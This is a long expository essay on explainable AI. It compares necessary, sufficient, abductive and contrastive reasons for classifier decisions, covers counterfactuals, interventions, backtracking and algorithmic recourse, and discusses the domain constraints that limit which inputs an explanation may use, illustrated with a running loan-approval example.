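Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons, when they exist, fit human preferences better than sufficient ones. They cite psychological research in which people preferred short explanations, but they did not test the five types on people. "Had it not been hot" covers both mild and freezing days, whereas sufficient reasons list the alternatives separately. The hot day with a climber has one global necessary reason and eight global sufficient ones.

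Even in this example, the short explanation omits information, since the friend can't tell from "Had it not been hot" whether the alternative was the mountain or the cinema. A larger problem is that necessary reasons often don't exist. In this classifier, which has just three values per feature, seven of the nine inputs have a local necessary reason and only the three beach inputs have a global one.

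The rejected loan applicant has no necessary reason of either kind. "Had your income not been £30,000, you would have been approved" is false, because the applicant would also have been rejected with an income of £29,000. The same goes for every other set of features, since the applicant's record could always have been slightly worse in all of them. Almost every other applicant also lacks a necessary reason, because almost any rejected record could be worse and almost any approved record could be better.

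Whether a necessary reason exists can also depend on how the form records the applicant's details, even when the lender's rule and decisions stay the same. The other lender from earlier approves everyone with an income of £44,000 or more and ignores everything else on the form. If the form records the amount, a rejected applicant normally has no necessary reason. If it records only the answer to "Is your income at least £44,000?", then "no" is a global necessary reason for rejection.

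Amgoud and Cooper reply that credulous reasons can also be missing when an explainer may use only features that a person can change. This is true, but a missing credulous reason then means that no change within the applicant's power would have brought approval, which is an important fact about the applicant's situation. A necessary reason, however, may be missing simply because of the number of values on the form.

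Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, close much of this gap by allowing a reason to contain a set of values for a feature instead of a single value. Their example is Susan, an overweight patient with blood type A, whom a classifier judges susceptible to a disease. Changing her to normal weight and type O reverses the judgement, but changing her to underweight and type AB does not. By contrast, the broader condition "overweight, or blood type A, B or AB" can be violated only by type O with normal weight or type O with underweight, and both combinations reverse the judgement.

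By their definition, the freezing day with a reader does have necessary reasons, such as "freezing or mild" and "reading or climbing". For the loan, "an income below £44,000" becomes a necessary reason as long as the other features stay fixed. But "had your income not been below £44,000" is a roundabout way of saying "had your income been £44,000 or more". When reasons can use sets of values, a necessary reason and a list of sufficient ones can convey the same information, and the choice between them is then a matter of wording.

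Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, extend the vocabulary differently, by allowing conditions that relate features to one another. If a class contains exactly the inputs where two yes-or-no features agree, it has no core value, but "the two features are equal" is true of every input in it. They also point out that global necessary reasons can reveal bias, regardless of what any one applicant wants. For example, a classifier is biased if being male is a necessary condition for getting a loan.

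### The link between "why" and "why not"

Logicians had already studied explanations of this sort, but their terms overlap confusingly with those used here. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines a sufficient reason as a minimal set of the input's own values that guarantees the *actual* decision, whereas Amgoud and Cooper use the term for reasons *against* that decision. Darwiche and Hirth's sufficient reason, which others call an abductive explanation, is the kind of answer given to "Why reject?" in the loan example.

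Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a college that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and who also have good grades, have work experience or have applied before. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not good. His admission has two abductive explanations:

- he passed the exam and has applied before;
- he passed the exam and has work experience.

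Greg's admission also has two contrastive explanations, the minimal sets of changes that answer "why not". One is the exam alone. The other is his earlier application together with his work experience, because lacking only one of these would not have led to a refusal.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that a decision's abductive explanations determine its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Each contrastive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the abductive ones, meaning a minimal set of features that overlaps with every one of them, and the reverse also holds. The proof rests on a 1987 result by Raymond Reiter about diagnosing faults. If a set of changed features missed some abductive explanation, that explanation would still guarantee the decision. If the set overlaps with every abductive explanation, the unchanged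 features no longer guarantee the decision, so some change to the features in the set must reverse it.

So changing one feature alone can reverse the decision exactly when that feature appears in every abductive explanation, as the exam does for Greg. Darwiche and Hirth call such a value a necessary characteristic. They warn that changing two such values at once may restore the original decision, just as changing both "mild" and "climbing" can lead back to the mountain.

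Ignatiev and his co-authors also listed every abductive and contrastive explanation for the decisions of tree-based classifiers on six public datasets. On average, decisions had somewhat more contrastive explanations (2.0 to 66.8 per decision, depending on the dataset) than abductive ones (1.8 to 59.2). The contrastive explanations were also shorter, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features against 1.9 to 7.5. In another experiment, a classifier was trained to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. Many of the single-pixel contrastive explanations were at the edge of the image, where the program that generated the fakes tended to leave a few grey pixels that the classifier had learned to detect.

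Contrastive explanations resemble local necessary reasons, but they guarantee only that *some* change to the listed features reverses the decision, not that *every* change does. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, give the example of an applicant rejected with medium grades and a failed essay. One contrastive explanation consists of the grades and the essay. The applicant would have been admitted with high grades and a pass, but not with low grades and a pass. Amgoud and Cooper conclude that such explanations are of no use to a human user when features have more than two values. That seems too harsh, since people already know that high grades are better than low ones. The criticism is stronger for blood types or postcodes, where the right change isn't obvious, and for an applicant who knows that income matters but not how much more would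 be enough.

### Checking a reason and finding one

Amgoud and Cooper compare how hard it is to check a proposed reason with how hard it is to find one. They assume the classifier is a known logical formula over *n* yes-or-no features.

| Type of reason | Checking | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | co-NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Local necessary | linear | NP-hard |
| Global sufficient | co-NP-complete | NP-hard |
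| Sceptical sufficient | co-NP-complete | linear |
| Credulous sufficient | linear | NP-hard |

"Linear" means the time grows in proportion to *n*. The other two labels mark problems with no known method that is fast in every case. For a co-NP-complete check, a single counterexample can show that a proposed reason is false, but confirming a true one may require ruling out exponentially many inputs.

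To check a credulous reason, the lender only has to run the classifier once on the changed input. A global or sceptical reason must hold for every input of a certain kind, so checking it is much harder. Sceptical reasons are easy to find, though, when all the features are yes-or-no. If one exists, the input with every feature reversed must contain it, and that complete input is then a sceptical reason too, so the explainer can just reverse every feature and check the class. The resulting reason is valid but not useful, because the applicant would have to change every feature. With more than two values per feature, this shortcut no longer works, and checking a local necessary reason becomes co-NP-complete, because the number of ways to change its values multiplies.

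These are worst cases. Each NP-hard search in the table takes at most *n* calls to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true and is often fast in practice. A lender with at least one approved applicant on file has a credulous reason to give anyone it rejects, though that reason is probably not a good one.

The difficulty of computing these reasons also depends heavily on the type of classifier. Calautti and his co-authors found that global necessary reasons are easy to check for a perceptron, which adds up weighted features and applies a cut-off as the lender does, but that checking them is co-NP-complete for networks with several layers. For a decision tree, Darwiche and Ji show that a decision has at most as many contrastive ("why not") explanations as the tree has end points in other classes, so it is feasible to compute them all. *On the Explanatory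 Power of Decision Trees* (2021) reports that computing all the abductive ("why") explanations, by contrast, is typically infeasible.

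## Changing an input and changing the world

"With an income of £44,000 you would have got the loan" is true of the lender's rule if the debt stays at £10,000 and the applicant still has 2 years in the job. The lender can keep both fixed by changing only the income entered, but the applicant may not be able to. Suppose the applicant's present employer never pays more than £35,000, so the applicant must change jobs to earn £44,000. Years in the job then fall to 0, the score is 44 − 20 + 0 = 24, and the lender rejects the application again. A new job would have to pay £50,000 to bring the score up to 30.

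An applicant who took the explanation as advice could therefore change jobs, earn exactly the income it named and still not get the loan. It is less clear whether the explanation was false, because that depends on what should stay the same when we suppose a fact had been different. Philosophers and computer scientists have two main accounts of this.

### Nearby worlds

Lewis's opening example of a counterfactual to be judged by the closest possible worlds was "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". Everyday resemblance is the wrong test of which worlds are close. Kment (2006), in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, discusses a standard example, "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear catastrophe." This seems true, yet a world in which Nixon presses the button and the signal fails in the wire looks far more like ours than a world in which the catastrophe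 happens. Judging closeness by overall resemblance would therefore make the counterfactual false.

Lewis therefore ranked the kinds of similarity. The most important is avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature, the second is matching as much of our history as possible exactly, and the third is avoiding small violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. By this ranking, the closest world in which Nixon presses the button is exactly like ours until shortly before he does. Then a "small miracle" occurs, such as a few extra neurons firing in his brain, after which the laws operate as usual and the missiles fly. A second small miracle in the wire would not restore an exact match, because Nixon's finger has left traces on the button and light from the scene has left the room. Removing every trace would take a very large miracle.

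In the loan example, the closest world in which the applicant earns £44,000 matches the real one until shortly before the application. If the employer sometimes gives large pay rises, a small departure from history is enough, so the applicant keeps the 2 years in the job and the lender approves. If the employer has a strict pay limit of £35,000, it is unclear whether an exception to the limit or a move to another employer is the smaller departure. If the move is smaller, the applicant loses the 2 years in the job, and "With an income of £44,000 you would have got the loan" is false.

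Lewis accepted that the right notion of closeness varies with the conversation. Kment gives an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A man called Frank is on the tenth floor of a building with no safety net below, and it seems that he would be badly hurt if he jumped. Frank replies that he is sensible and would never jump without first putting up a net, so if he jumped, he would be fine. Each claim seems right in its own setting, though Lewis regarded the first reading as the default.

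When researchers apply this account to classifiers, they usually simplify it. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) treats the possible inputs as the worlds. In the loan example, a world consists of three numbers, and the closest world with an income of 44 has the same debt and the same years in the job. This makes the counterfactual easy to evaluate, but only because these worlds leave out everything except the three inputs, including the applicant's employer.

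### Interventions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced the comparison of worlds with a structural causal model. Background variables get their values from outside the model, and each remaining variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. To suppose that a variable had been different, one deletes its equation, sets its value and leaves the other equations in place. Pearl calls this an intervention. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2023) describe the calculation of a counterfactual in three steps: abduction, action and prediction.

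Suppose that people with higher pay clear their debts faster, so that

debt = *b* − income / 5,

where *b* is a background variable for everything else that affects a person's debt. To find out what would have happened if the applicant had earned £40,000:

1. Abduction: infer the background from the facts. With an income of 30 and a debt of 10, *b* must be 16.
2. Action: set income to 40, whatever normally determines it.
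3. Prediction: work out the rest. The debt is 16 − 8 = 8, the years in the job stay at 2, and the score is 40 − 16 + 6 = 30.

In this model, an income of £40,000 would have been enough. The usual explanation, which holds the debt at £10,000, overstates the required pay rise by £4,000.

Intervening on a variable can change only that variable and its effects. In the new-job example, income and years in the job both depend on which job the applicant has, but neither causes the other. Intervening on income alone would therefore set it to 44 and leave the years at 2, and the lender would approve. The years would fall to 0 only if the intervention were on the job itself. Pearl's method gives a definite answer only after someone has decided what the applicant would change.

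Wachter and colleagues write about the "closest possible world", but they place their proposal closer to Pearl than to Lewis. They compare their changes to variables with Pearl's "mini-surgeries" rather than Lewis's miracles, and add that the method requires no knowledge of the causal structure of the world. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, instead group the proposal with the possible-worlds approach. According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, it holds every other feature fixed, so it neither follows the effects of a change nor traces its causes.

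Much of this disagreement depends on which system the causal model represents. If the model contains only the classifier, each feature affects the decision and no feature affects another, so changing income alone is an ordinary intervention. If it also contains the applicant's employer and bank account, keeping the debt at 10 while income changes requires a second intervention. Wachter and colleagues suggested calculating a change of income together with a change of career to keep the counterfactual realistic, but their search procedure does not do this by itself.

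### A profile and a way to reach it

The practical problem, as Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) put it in *Algorithmic Recourse*, is that counterfactual explanations show people where they need to get to, but not how to get there. A later survey by Karimi and colleagues separates two questions that a rejected loan applicant might ask: what profile would have led to the loan, and what actions would have led to that profile.

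The first is the search for the nearest counterfactual:

minimise dist(*x*, *x*′), subject to *h*(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*) and *x*′ = *x* + δ.

Here δ (delta) is the list of changes to the features, and the search can choose each change independently of the others. The second question leads to a different problem:

minimise cost(*a*; *x*) over *a* ∈ *A*(*x*), subject to *h*(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*) and *x*′ = *S*(*a*; *x*).

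Here *A*(*x*) is the set of actions open to the person, cost(*a*; *x*) is the effort *a* would take, and *S*(*a*; *x*) is the profile that would result, computed by Pearl's three steps. Actionability, meaning which actions are open to someone, is part of the question of the domain. Solving the first problem gives only a profile, while solving the second gives an action and the profile it produces, and so answers both questions.

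Changing an input and changing the world can lead to different advice. The applicant's nearest counterfactual under the first formula is an income of 44, at a distance of 1.4, followed by a debt of 3, at 1.75. Suppose that more pay requires a new job, and that actions are compared by the size of the change on the same scales. The new job must pay £20,000 more than the old one, a change of 20 / 10 = 2, whereas paying off £7,000 of debt is still a change of 1.75. Reducing the debt is therefore the smaller change, but an explanation that gave only the nearest counterfactual would not have mentioned it.

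The distance between two profiles is normally the same in both directions, but the effort needed to move between them can differ. Karimi and colleagues point out, for example, that spending $500 is easier than saving it. They argue that people who want recourse need the easiest action more than the nearest profile. Yet the vast majority of the more than 50 technical papers they reviewed produced profiles rather than recommendations.

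*S*(*a*; *x*) requires a causal model of the applicant's world, which records of past applicants cannot determine by themselves. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reviews a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also reviews a method that finds actions that succeed with high probability, using only a diagram of which variables affect which, without the equations. A lender may not be able to do better than this, since few lenders know the equations linking their applicants' pay, debts and careers.

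Karimi and colleagues note that researchers commonly assume that actions which would have worked in the past will also work now. This is false in the loan example. If the applicant had taken a job paying £44,000 two years ago instead of the present one, the lender would have approved the loan. Taking the same job today gives a score of 24, which is too low for approval. If the debt stays the same, the pay needed for approval falls from £50,000 at the start of the new job to £47,000 after one year and £44,000 after two.

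### How much one counterfactual explains

Some critics think that a lone counterfactual also does badly at explaining the classifier, quite apart from any advice. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, base their argument on the philosophy of science. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain an event, one must give the causes on which it depends and show how it depends on them.
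2. Doing so takes an equation, or some other generalisation, that correctly describes how the event would change under interventions on its causes.
3. The values of the input features cause a classifier's prediction.
4. A counterfactual gives one alternative input and its result, without any such equation.
5. A counterfactual by itself therefore explains little.

The argument for the first premise starts from an older theory, on which explaining an event meant deducing it from general laws. For example, every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, and John Jones regularly takes them, so John Jones avoids pregnancy. The deduction is sound, but it doesn't explain why he avoids pregnancy, because the pills are not the cause. The second premise comes from the philosopher James Woodward, whose theory requires the generalisation to be at least approximately true and to give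 the right result for at least one intervention that changes the outcome.

White and d'Avila Garcez illustrate the fourth premise with Mr Jones, who earns $32,000 and is refused a loan that the bank would have granted if he earned $35,000. He cannot tell from this whether his salary has no effect until it reaches exactly $35,000, or whether $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. They ask readers to imagine physicists who listed such instances instead of looking for the governing equations. They also object that Wachter and colleagues borrowed a condition from the theory of knowledge without arguing that it makes for a good explanation.

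White and d'Avila Garcez's remedy, a method called CLEAR, fits an equation to the classifier's behaviour near the input and reports it along with some counterfactuals. In one example, a neural network gave a person a probability of 0.26 of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's record to "married" raised the probability to 0.57, while the equation predicted 0.61. CLEAR reports this error, which is small, but the same kind of inaccuracy led Wachter and colleagues to avoid simplified models. White and d'Avila Garcez also admit that such equations can be too complex for people without technical training, and that a bank customer may only want to know which features mattered most.

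The fourth premise is surely right, as the example of the lender with the different rule showed. But "little" is a matter of degree. The applicant who is told about £44,000 learns that income counts and that an extra £14,000 is enough if everything else stays the same. This may be the only part of the equation that matters to someone deciding whether to ask for a rise.

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, draws a more moderate conclusion from the same theory, that counterfactuals provide genuine causal information. By Woodward's definition, *X* is a direct cause of *Y*, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on *X* changes *Y* while the other variables stay fixed. Running the classifier again with an income of 44 and the same debt and years in the job is such an intervention. It changes the decision, so income is a cause of the rejection.

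Baron distinguishes two guarantees. "Basic causal certification" guarantees that the information a method gives is always causal, and "complete causal certification" that it always covers all the causes. The usual methods do not reliably provide complete certification. Changing the debt to 3 or the years in the job to 7 would also reverse the decision, so both are causes by Woodward's definition, but a search that returns only the nearest counterfactual leaves them out. Baron thinks this matters most to people who want to contest a decision, because they need to know whether race, for instance, played a part. He therefore recommends adding interventions on the model to the usual search to find the remaining causes.

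These may not be causes at all. Baron himself warns that a true counterfactual need not be causal. If a diamond's molecules were not in a tight lattice, it would not be hard, but the lattice constitutes the hardness rather than causing it. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that classifiers are abstract mathematical objects whose outputs depend on their inputs but are not caused by them. Only the computer that runs the classifier goes through causal steps. This is a reason to reject the third premise above, but a single counterfactual would still not be enough for an explanation. Buijsman keeps most of Woodward's theory but replaces causation with counterfactual dependence, so an explanation still has to show a pattern of dependence, and one counterfactual shows only one point in that pattern.

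### True of the model, unclear about the world

Defenders of the usual method can reply to the example of the new job that the explanation is about the classifier, and anyone who can run the classifier can set its inputs independently. The template even includes the condition that all other variables remain constant. The applicant who changed jobs submitted a different input, with 0 years in the job instead of 2, so the second rejection does not show that the first explanation was false. Baron likewise distinguishes the causes of a model's output from the causal relations among income, postcode and other variables in society, and from what a person can control.

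This reply works well for features that a person could not change and for which it is hard even to say what a change would mean. Kasirzadeh and Smart consider Nora, whose mortgage application an algorithm rejects, and the claim that she would have been accepted if she had not been Latina. To evaluate this as a claim about Nora, we need to know what race is and what else about her life would have been different, and scholars disagree about both. But if race is one of the model's inputs, anyone can change that entry and run the model again. The result shows whether the model's decision depends directly on the entry, but not whether her race affected the decision in other ways, such as through her income.

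The reply is weaker when the lender gives the explanation to the applicant, because "If you had earned £44,000" sounds like a remark about the applicant's life. Showing people what they could change was also one of Wachter and colleagues' three aims. *Counterfactuals Without Worlds*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that many such explanations are under-specified rather than false. Finding an input that reverses a classifier's decision answers a "syntactic question about a model". Someone who presents that input as an explanation, advice or grounds for a challenge must also say what could have been different, why it would have mattered and for whom.

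The paper identifies three common faults. Explanations leave out the range of relevant alternatives, hold features fixed that causally depend on the one being changed, and lose sight of the person and the institution that the advice is meant to serve. It proposes that each explanation come with a "counterfactual contract" that has six entries. For the loan, the lender might fill them in like this:

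| Entry | For "an income of £44,000" |
|---|---|
| Contrast | approval rather than rejection |
| Modal space (the alternatives that count) | the same applicant, with any income the present employer might pay |
| Causal commitments | a pay rise leaves the debt and the years in the job as they are |
| Admissible actions | asking for a pay rise |
| Stability of the decision rule | the formula and the cut-off stay the same until the applicant reapplies |
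| Answerability relation | the lender must justify the decision to the applicant |

If the employer never pays more than £35,000, the second entry rules out the explanation, and the lender has to offer a different one. If the applicant means to change jobs, the third entry is wrong and the required income is £50,000. The paper argues that the entries are separable. The loan example supports this, because a lender could be right about the effects of a pay rise and still mislead the applicant by raising the cut-off the following month.

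By filling in the contract, the lender states its assumption about how pay, debt and job are connected, so the applicant can check it. This does not show the lender how they are really connected. Most of the entries would fit into a sentence: "If your present employer had raised your pay to £44,000 and your debt had stayed the same, our current rule would have approved the loan." The applicant probably knows better than the lender whether such a rise is possible.

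### Backtracking

When Frank said that he would have put up a net, he was asking how his jump would have come about. Philosophers call this backtracking. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the causal laws and changes the background conditions, whereas an intervention keeps the background conditions and breaks one of the laws. According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, psychologists have found that people reason in both ways. People are more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of the supposed event, and mostly don't when asked about its effects.

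Von Kügelgen and colleagues show how the two differ using a model with three variables, where *X* = *b*₁, *Y* = *X* + *b*₂ and *Z* = *X* + *Y* + *b*₃. The observed values are *X* = 1, *Y* = 2 and *Z* = 2, so the background values *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are 1, 1 and −1. The table shows what would have happened if *Y* had been 3.

| How *Y* comes to be 3 | *X* | *Z* |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention on *Y* | 1 | 3 |
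| Backtracking: *b*₂ rises by 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking: *b*₁ rises by 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Backtracking: both rise by 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The intervention has one result, but backtracking has infinitely many, because *b*₁ and *b*₂ can share the increase in any proportion. To choose among them, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability distribution over alternative backgrounds, which would usually favour those close to the actual one. If this is a normal distribution centred on the actual values, the most likely result divides the increase between *b*₁ and *b*₂ in proportion to their variances.

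They suggest using this to explain classifiers by asking which input would most probably have accompanied the other decision. For the loan, we can again use the equation debt = *b* − income / 5, with income, *b* and years in the job as the background, and measure changes in them on the usual scales of 10, 4 and 2. If smaller total distances are more probable, the most probable approved applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 8, at a distance of 1. The familiar counterfactual, with an income of 44 and a debt of 10, is now at a distance of 2.1, which is 1.4 for income plus 0.7 for *b*. With *b* at 16, someone earning £44,000 would owe only £7,200, so *b* has to rise to 18.8 to keep the debt at £10,000.

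Backtracking counterfactuals tend to resemble the records of real people, because the laws that produced those records still hold. They also require less causal knowledge than interventions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the answers depend only on the values the variables take for each setting of the background, not on which variable causes which. They consider interventions right for recourse and backtracking a promising alternative for understanding or contesting a decision. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee, 2025) goes further and uses backtracking to generate actionable explanations. It presents its method, BRACE, as more efficient than earlier methods that take causes into account.

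Because backtracking is insensitive to causal direction, its explanations can mislead people who use them as advice. Suppose that higher pay does not reduce debt, and that people who earn more owe less only because careful people tend both to earn more and to borrow less. If the numbers fit the same equation, backtracking still gives an income of £40,000 and a debt of £8,000. But an applicant who got a rise to £40,000 would still owe £10,000, and the lender would reject the application with a score of 26.

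## The domain: which inputs a counterfactual may use

The rejected applicant's score is 14 points short, and each extra year in the job adds 3 points, so 4.67 more years, for a total of 6.67, would be enough. If the lender's form takes only whole years, the applicant needs 5 more, because six years in the job give a score of 28, which is too low, and seven give 31, which is enough. The lender's rule is the same in both cases, but the domain, the set of inputs from which a counterfactual may come, is different.

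The domain has four layers. The first two build up a space of inputs and the last two cut it down.

| Layer | What it admits | What it excludes in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Values | the values each feature can take | 6.67 years, on a form that takes whole years |
| Combinations | every mixture of those values | nothing more |
| Rules | the mixtures that can really occur | no earnings, but 10 years in a paid job |
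| Reach | the inputs that this person could bring about | an income of 44, if the employer never pays more than 35 |

Suppose the form accepts incomes from 0 to 200, debts from 0 to 100 and years in the job from 0 to 50, all in whole numbers. There are 201 × 101 × 51 = 1,035,351 combinations. If "income" means earnings from the present job, nobody can have an income of 0 and a year or more in that job, which excludes 5,050 of them. The lender's formula does not include this restriction. It gives a person with no earnings, no debt and 10 years in the job a score of exactly 30, which is enough for approval.

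Amgoud and Cooper do not restrict the domain beyond the second layer, and their proof that every input has a credulous sufficient reason relies on this. A classifier must put at least one input in each class, but every input in one of the classes might be impossible. If a lender approved only people with no earnings and 10 years in a paid job, a search restricted to possible applicants would find no counterfactual for anyone.

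Karimi and colleagues distinguish three requirements that researchers place on a counterfactual:

- **Domain-consistency:** its values lie within the range that the features allow.
- **Density-consistency:** it lies where the data suggest that inputs are common.
- **Prototypical-consistency:** it appears in the data itself, or is close to a typical example from the data.

They group all three requirements under plausibility, but only the last two depend on other applicants' records. An income of 44 with a debt of 10 and 2 years in the job is a possible entry on the form regardless of who else has applied.

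### Race at 0.3 and a grade average of 8.4

In their law-school experiment, Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals without limiting the domain. Their network had three inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. One input was race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search treated it as an ordinary number. For each of five students, they looked for the nearest input with an average predicted grade.

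They tried raw squared changes, squared changes each divided by the feature's standard deviation, and the MAD distance. With each distance, they first let race take any value. They then ran the search with race fixed at 0 and again with it fixed at 1, and kept the counterfactual closer to the original input.

| Distance | Race, when free | Grade average, race free | Grade average, race fixed at 0 or 1 |
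|---|---|---|---|
| Raw squared changes | −1.0 to 0.9 | 2.6 to 3.5 | −1.6 to 8.4 |
| Scaled by standard deviation | −0.4 to 0.4 | 2.7 to 3.5 | 2.6 to 3.5 |
| Scaled by MAD | 0.0 to 0.2 | 2.4 to 3.7 | 2.4 to 3.7 |

In the first search, where white was coded as 0 and black as 1, one white student's counterfactual had a race of 0.3 and another's had a race of −1.0. The search measured distance in raw units, so changing race by 1 added no more to the distance than changing one point on an exam where these students scored between 18 and 48. The search could therefore move the prediction by changing race while adding little to the distance.

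Fixing race at 0 or 1 removed these values but produced the absurd grades. Because race could no longer vary freely, the search changed the grade average, which was the next easiest feature to change. It lowered one student's average from 3.7 to −1.6 and produced the impossible 8.4 in the earlier example.

Rescaling solved the problem with the grades but not the one with race, which still took fractional values unless the experimenters fixed it. With race fixed, scaling by the standard deviation kept every grade average within 0.2 of its real value, and scaling by the MAD left them all unchanged. Limiting the domain rules out senseless values, whereas a distance only penalizes them, so a search may still choose one when the alternatives are penalized more.

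Wachter and colleagues also considered limiting race to values between 0 and 1, as researchers commonly do when they generate inputs to fool a classifier. This would have ruled out −1.0 but not 0.3. Such limits work better for continuous features, and in their diabetes experiment they kept every feature within the range found in the training data. A separate run for each combination of values works for a single yes-or-no feature but soon becomes impractical, since ten such features would need 1,024 runs.

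### Several columns for one feature

Many features have more than two values and no natural order, such as blood type or month of birth. Programs usually represent such a feature by one-hot encoding, which gives each value its own column. The column for the person's actual value contains 1 and the others contain 0. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) gives the example of a month, which takes 12 columns. Twelve columns of zeros and ones have 4,096 combinations, but only 12 stand for a month. A search that changes the columns independently could return someone born in both March and June, or in no month.

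To prevent this, the search needs the constraint

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₖ = 1, with every *x* equal to 0 or 1,

where *k* is the number of values. Both parts are necessary. Without the second, the search could put 0.5 in the column for March and 0.5 in the column for June.

Ordered features, such as level of education, can use thermometer encoding, in which each column records whether the person has reached a certain level.

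| Highest qualification | First degree or higher | Master's or higher | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School certificate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First degree | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Master's | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Doctorate | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The constraint is now *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ ≥ *x*₃, because nobody can reach a level without reaching the ones below it. It permits four of the eight combinations and excludes, for example, a doctorate without a first degree. The encoding also affects distance. Going from a school certificate to a doctorate changes three columns, and going to a first degree changes one. With one-hot encoding, each of these moves would change two columns, so a doctorate would seem as close as a first degree.

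### Rules that link features

Encoding constraints apply to the columns of a single feature, while other constraints connect different features. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, divide the latter into integrity constraints, which exclude certain inputs ("men cannot be pregnant"), and dependency constraints, in which one value implies another ("if it rains, the road is wet"). The same fact can often be written in either form. For example, "everyone who is pregnant is a woman" excludes the same inputs as "men cannot be pregnant". Some integrity constraints concern several inputs at once, such as the rule that no two students may share an identity card number.

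Gorji and Rubin give an example with more rules. A company uses a classifier to shortlist computer science graduates according to which of four courses they took: logic, knowledge representation, probability and artificial intelligence. The university has three rules:

- every student takes logic or probability;
- artificial intelligence requires probability;
- knowledge representation requires artificial intelligence or logic.

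These rules permit 9 of the 16 combinations. The classifier rejects a student who took only probability, but would accept the same student if they had also taken either artificial intelligence or knowledge representation. The university does not let anyone take only probability and knowledge representation, so the second change describes a student who could not exist. Removing inputs from a domain can only remove counterfactuals, so the distance to the nearest one either stays the same or increases.

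Guarantees become easier to give as the domain shrinks, because fewer inputs can break them. Take a student whom the classifier shortlists after courses in logic and knowledge representation only. The smallest set of facts that guarantees this decision depends on how one treats the impossible combinations:

| Impossible combinations | What guarantees the shortlisting |
|---|---|
| Count as rejections | logic, knowledge representation and no artificial intelligence |
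| Keep whatever class the classifier gives them | logic and knowledge representation |
| Have no class | knowledge representation |

Gorji and Rubin recommend the third treatment, in which the classifier is undefined on impossible inputs. They prove that the resulting reasons are never longer than those found by ignoring the rules, and are sometimes shorter. Counting impossible inputs as rejections gives the longest reasons.

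The same thing happens with counterfactual reasons in the weather example. On a freezing day with a reader, "skiing" is only a credulous reason against the cinema, because the classifier also chooses the cinema for a skier on a mild day. Suppose the slopes close in mild weather and nobody then names skiing as a favourite activity. The domain no longer includes the mild day with a skier. The two remaining inputs with skiing lead to the beach and the mountain, so "skiing" becomes a reason that always excludes the cinema.

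The freezing day with a reader also gains a necessary reason, although the classifier has not changed. Changing both the temperature and the activity now always changes the decision, because the only exception was the mild day with a skier.

Such a reason may be about the world rather than the classifier. Cooper and Amgoud show that a constraint can create "superfluous" reasons that reflect only the constraint. Their example is abstract, but a concrete version is a classifier that approves a medicine for everyone who isn't pregnant. For a male patient, "not pregnant" guarantees approval. Under the constraint that men cannot be pregnant, "male" also guarantees it, although the classifier never uses the patient's sex.

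There can be many superfluous reasons. Suppose an exam has 20 questions, the pass mark is 10, and a classifier looks only at whether the candidate passed. If a candidate answered everything correctly, any ten correct answers guarantee the decision, so there are 184,756 reasons in addition to "passed". The pass mark also makes counterfactual explanations longer. Changing "passed" to "failed" is enough to change the classifier's decision, but a real candidate would also have had to get 11 answers wrong.

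Cooper and Amgoud remove superfluous reasons by comparing coverage, meaning the set of possible inputs to which a reason applies. "Not pregnant" applies to all men and some women, while "male" applies only to men, so they keep "not pregnant" and drop "male". In the exam example, only "passed" remains. They designed this test for answers to "why" questions, but it can also be applied to "skiing" as a reason against the cinema. The test keeps "skiing", because no reason with wider coverage applies to a freezing day with a skier. That reason is still only as reliable as the rule about the slopes. If a resort started making artificial snow, people might ski on mild days, and the classifier would send them to the cinema.

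Cooper and Amgoud show that finding one of the shortest guarantees also takes much more computation when there are constraints. They propose searching only a sample of the possible inputs, such as a dataset. This greatly reduces the computation, but the explanations for different inputs may no longer be coherent with one another.

### Plausible inputs and reachable ones

The fourth layer of the domain, actionability, is different for each applicant, because an input can satisfy every rule and still be out of a particular person's reach. Karimi and colleagues sort features into three groups. A person can change some features directly, such as a bank balance. Others, such as a credit score, can change only as a result of something else, like regular debt payments. The rest, such as a birthplace, cannot change at all. Time in the job is hard to place in these groups, because an applicant can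 increase it only by waiting.

Whether a change is possible may also depend on circumstances, and the survey gives an example of each kind:

| The condition concerns | Example |
|---|---|
| the feature's own value before the change | age can only go up |
| another feature's value before the change | nobody can apply for credit on a temporary visa |
| the feature's own value after the change | a patient can have heart surgery only if smoking won't undo it |
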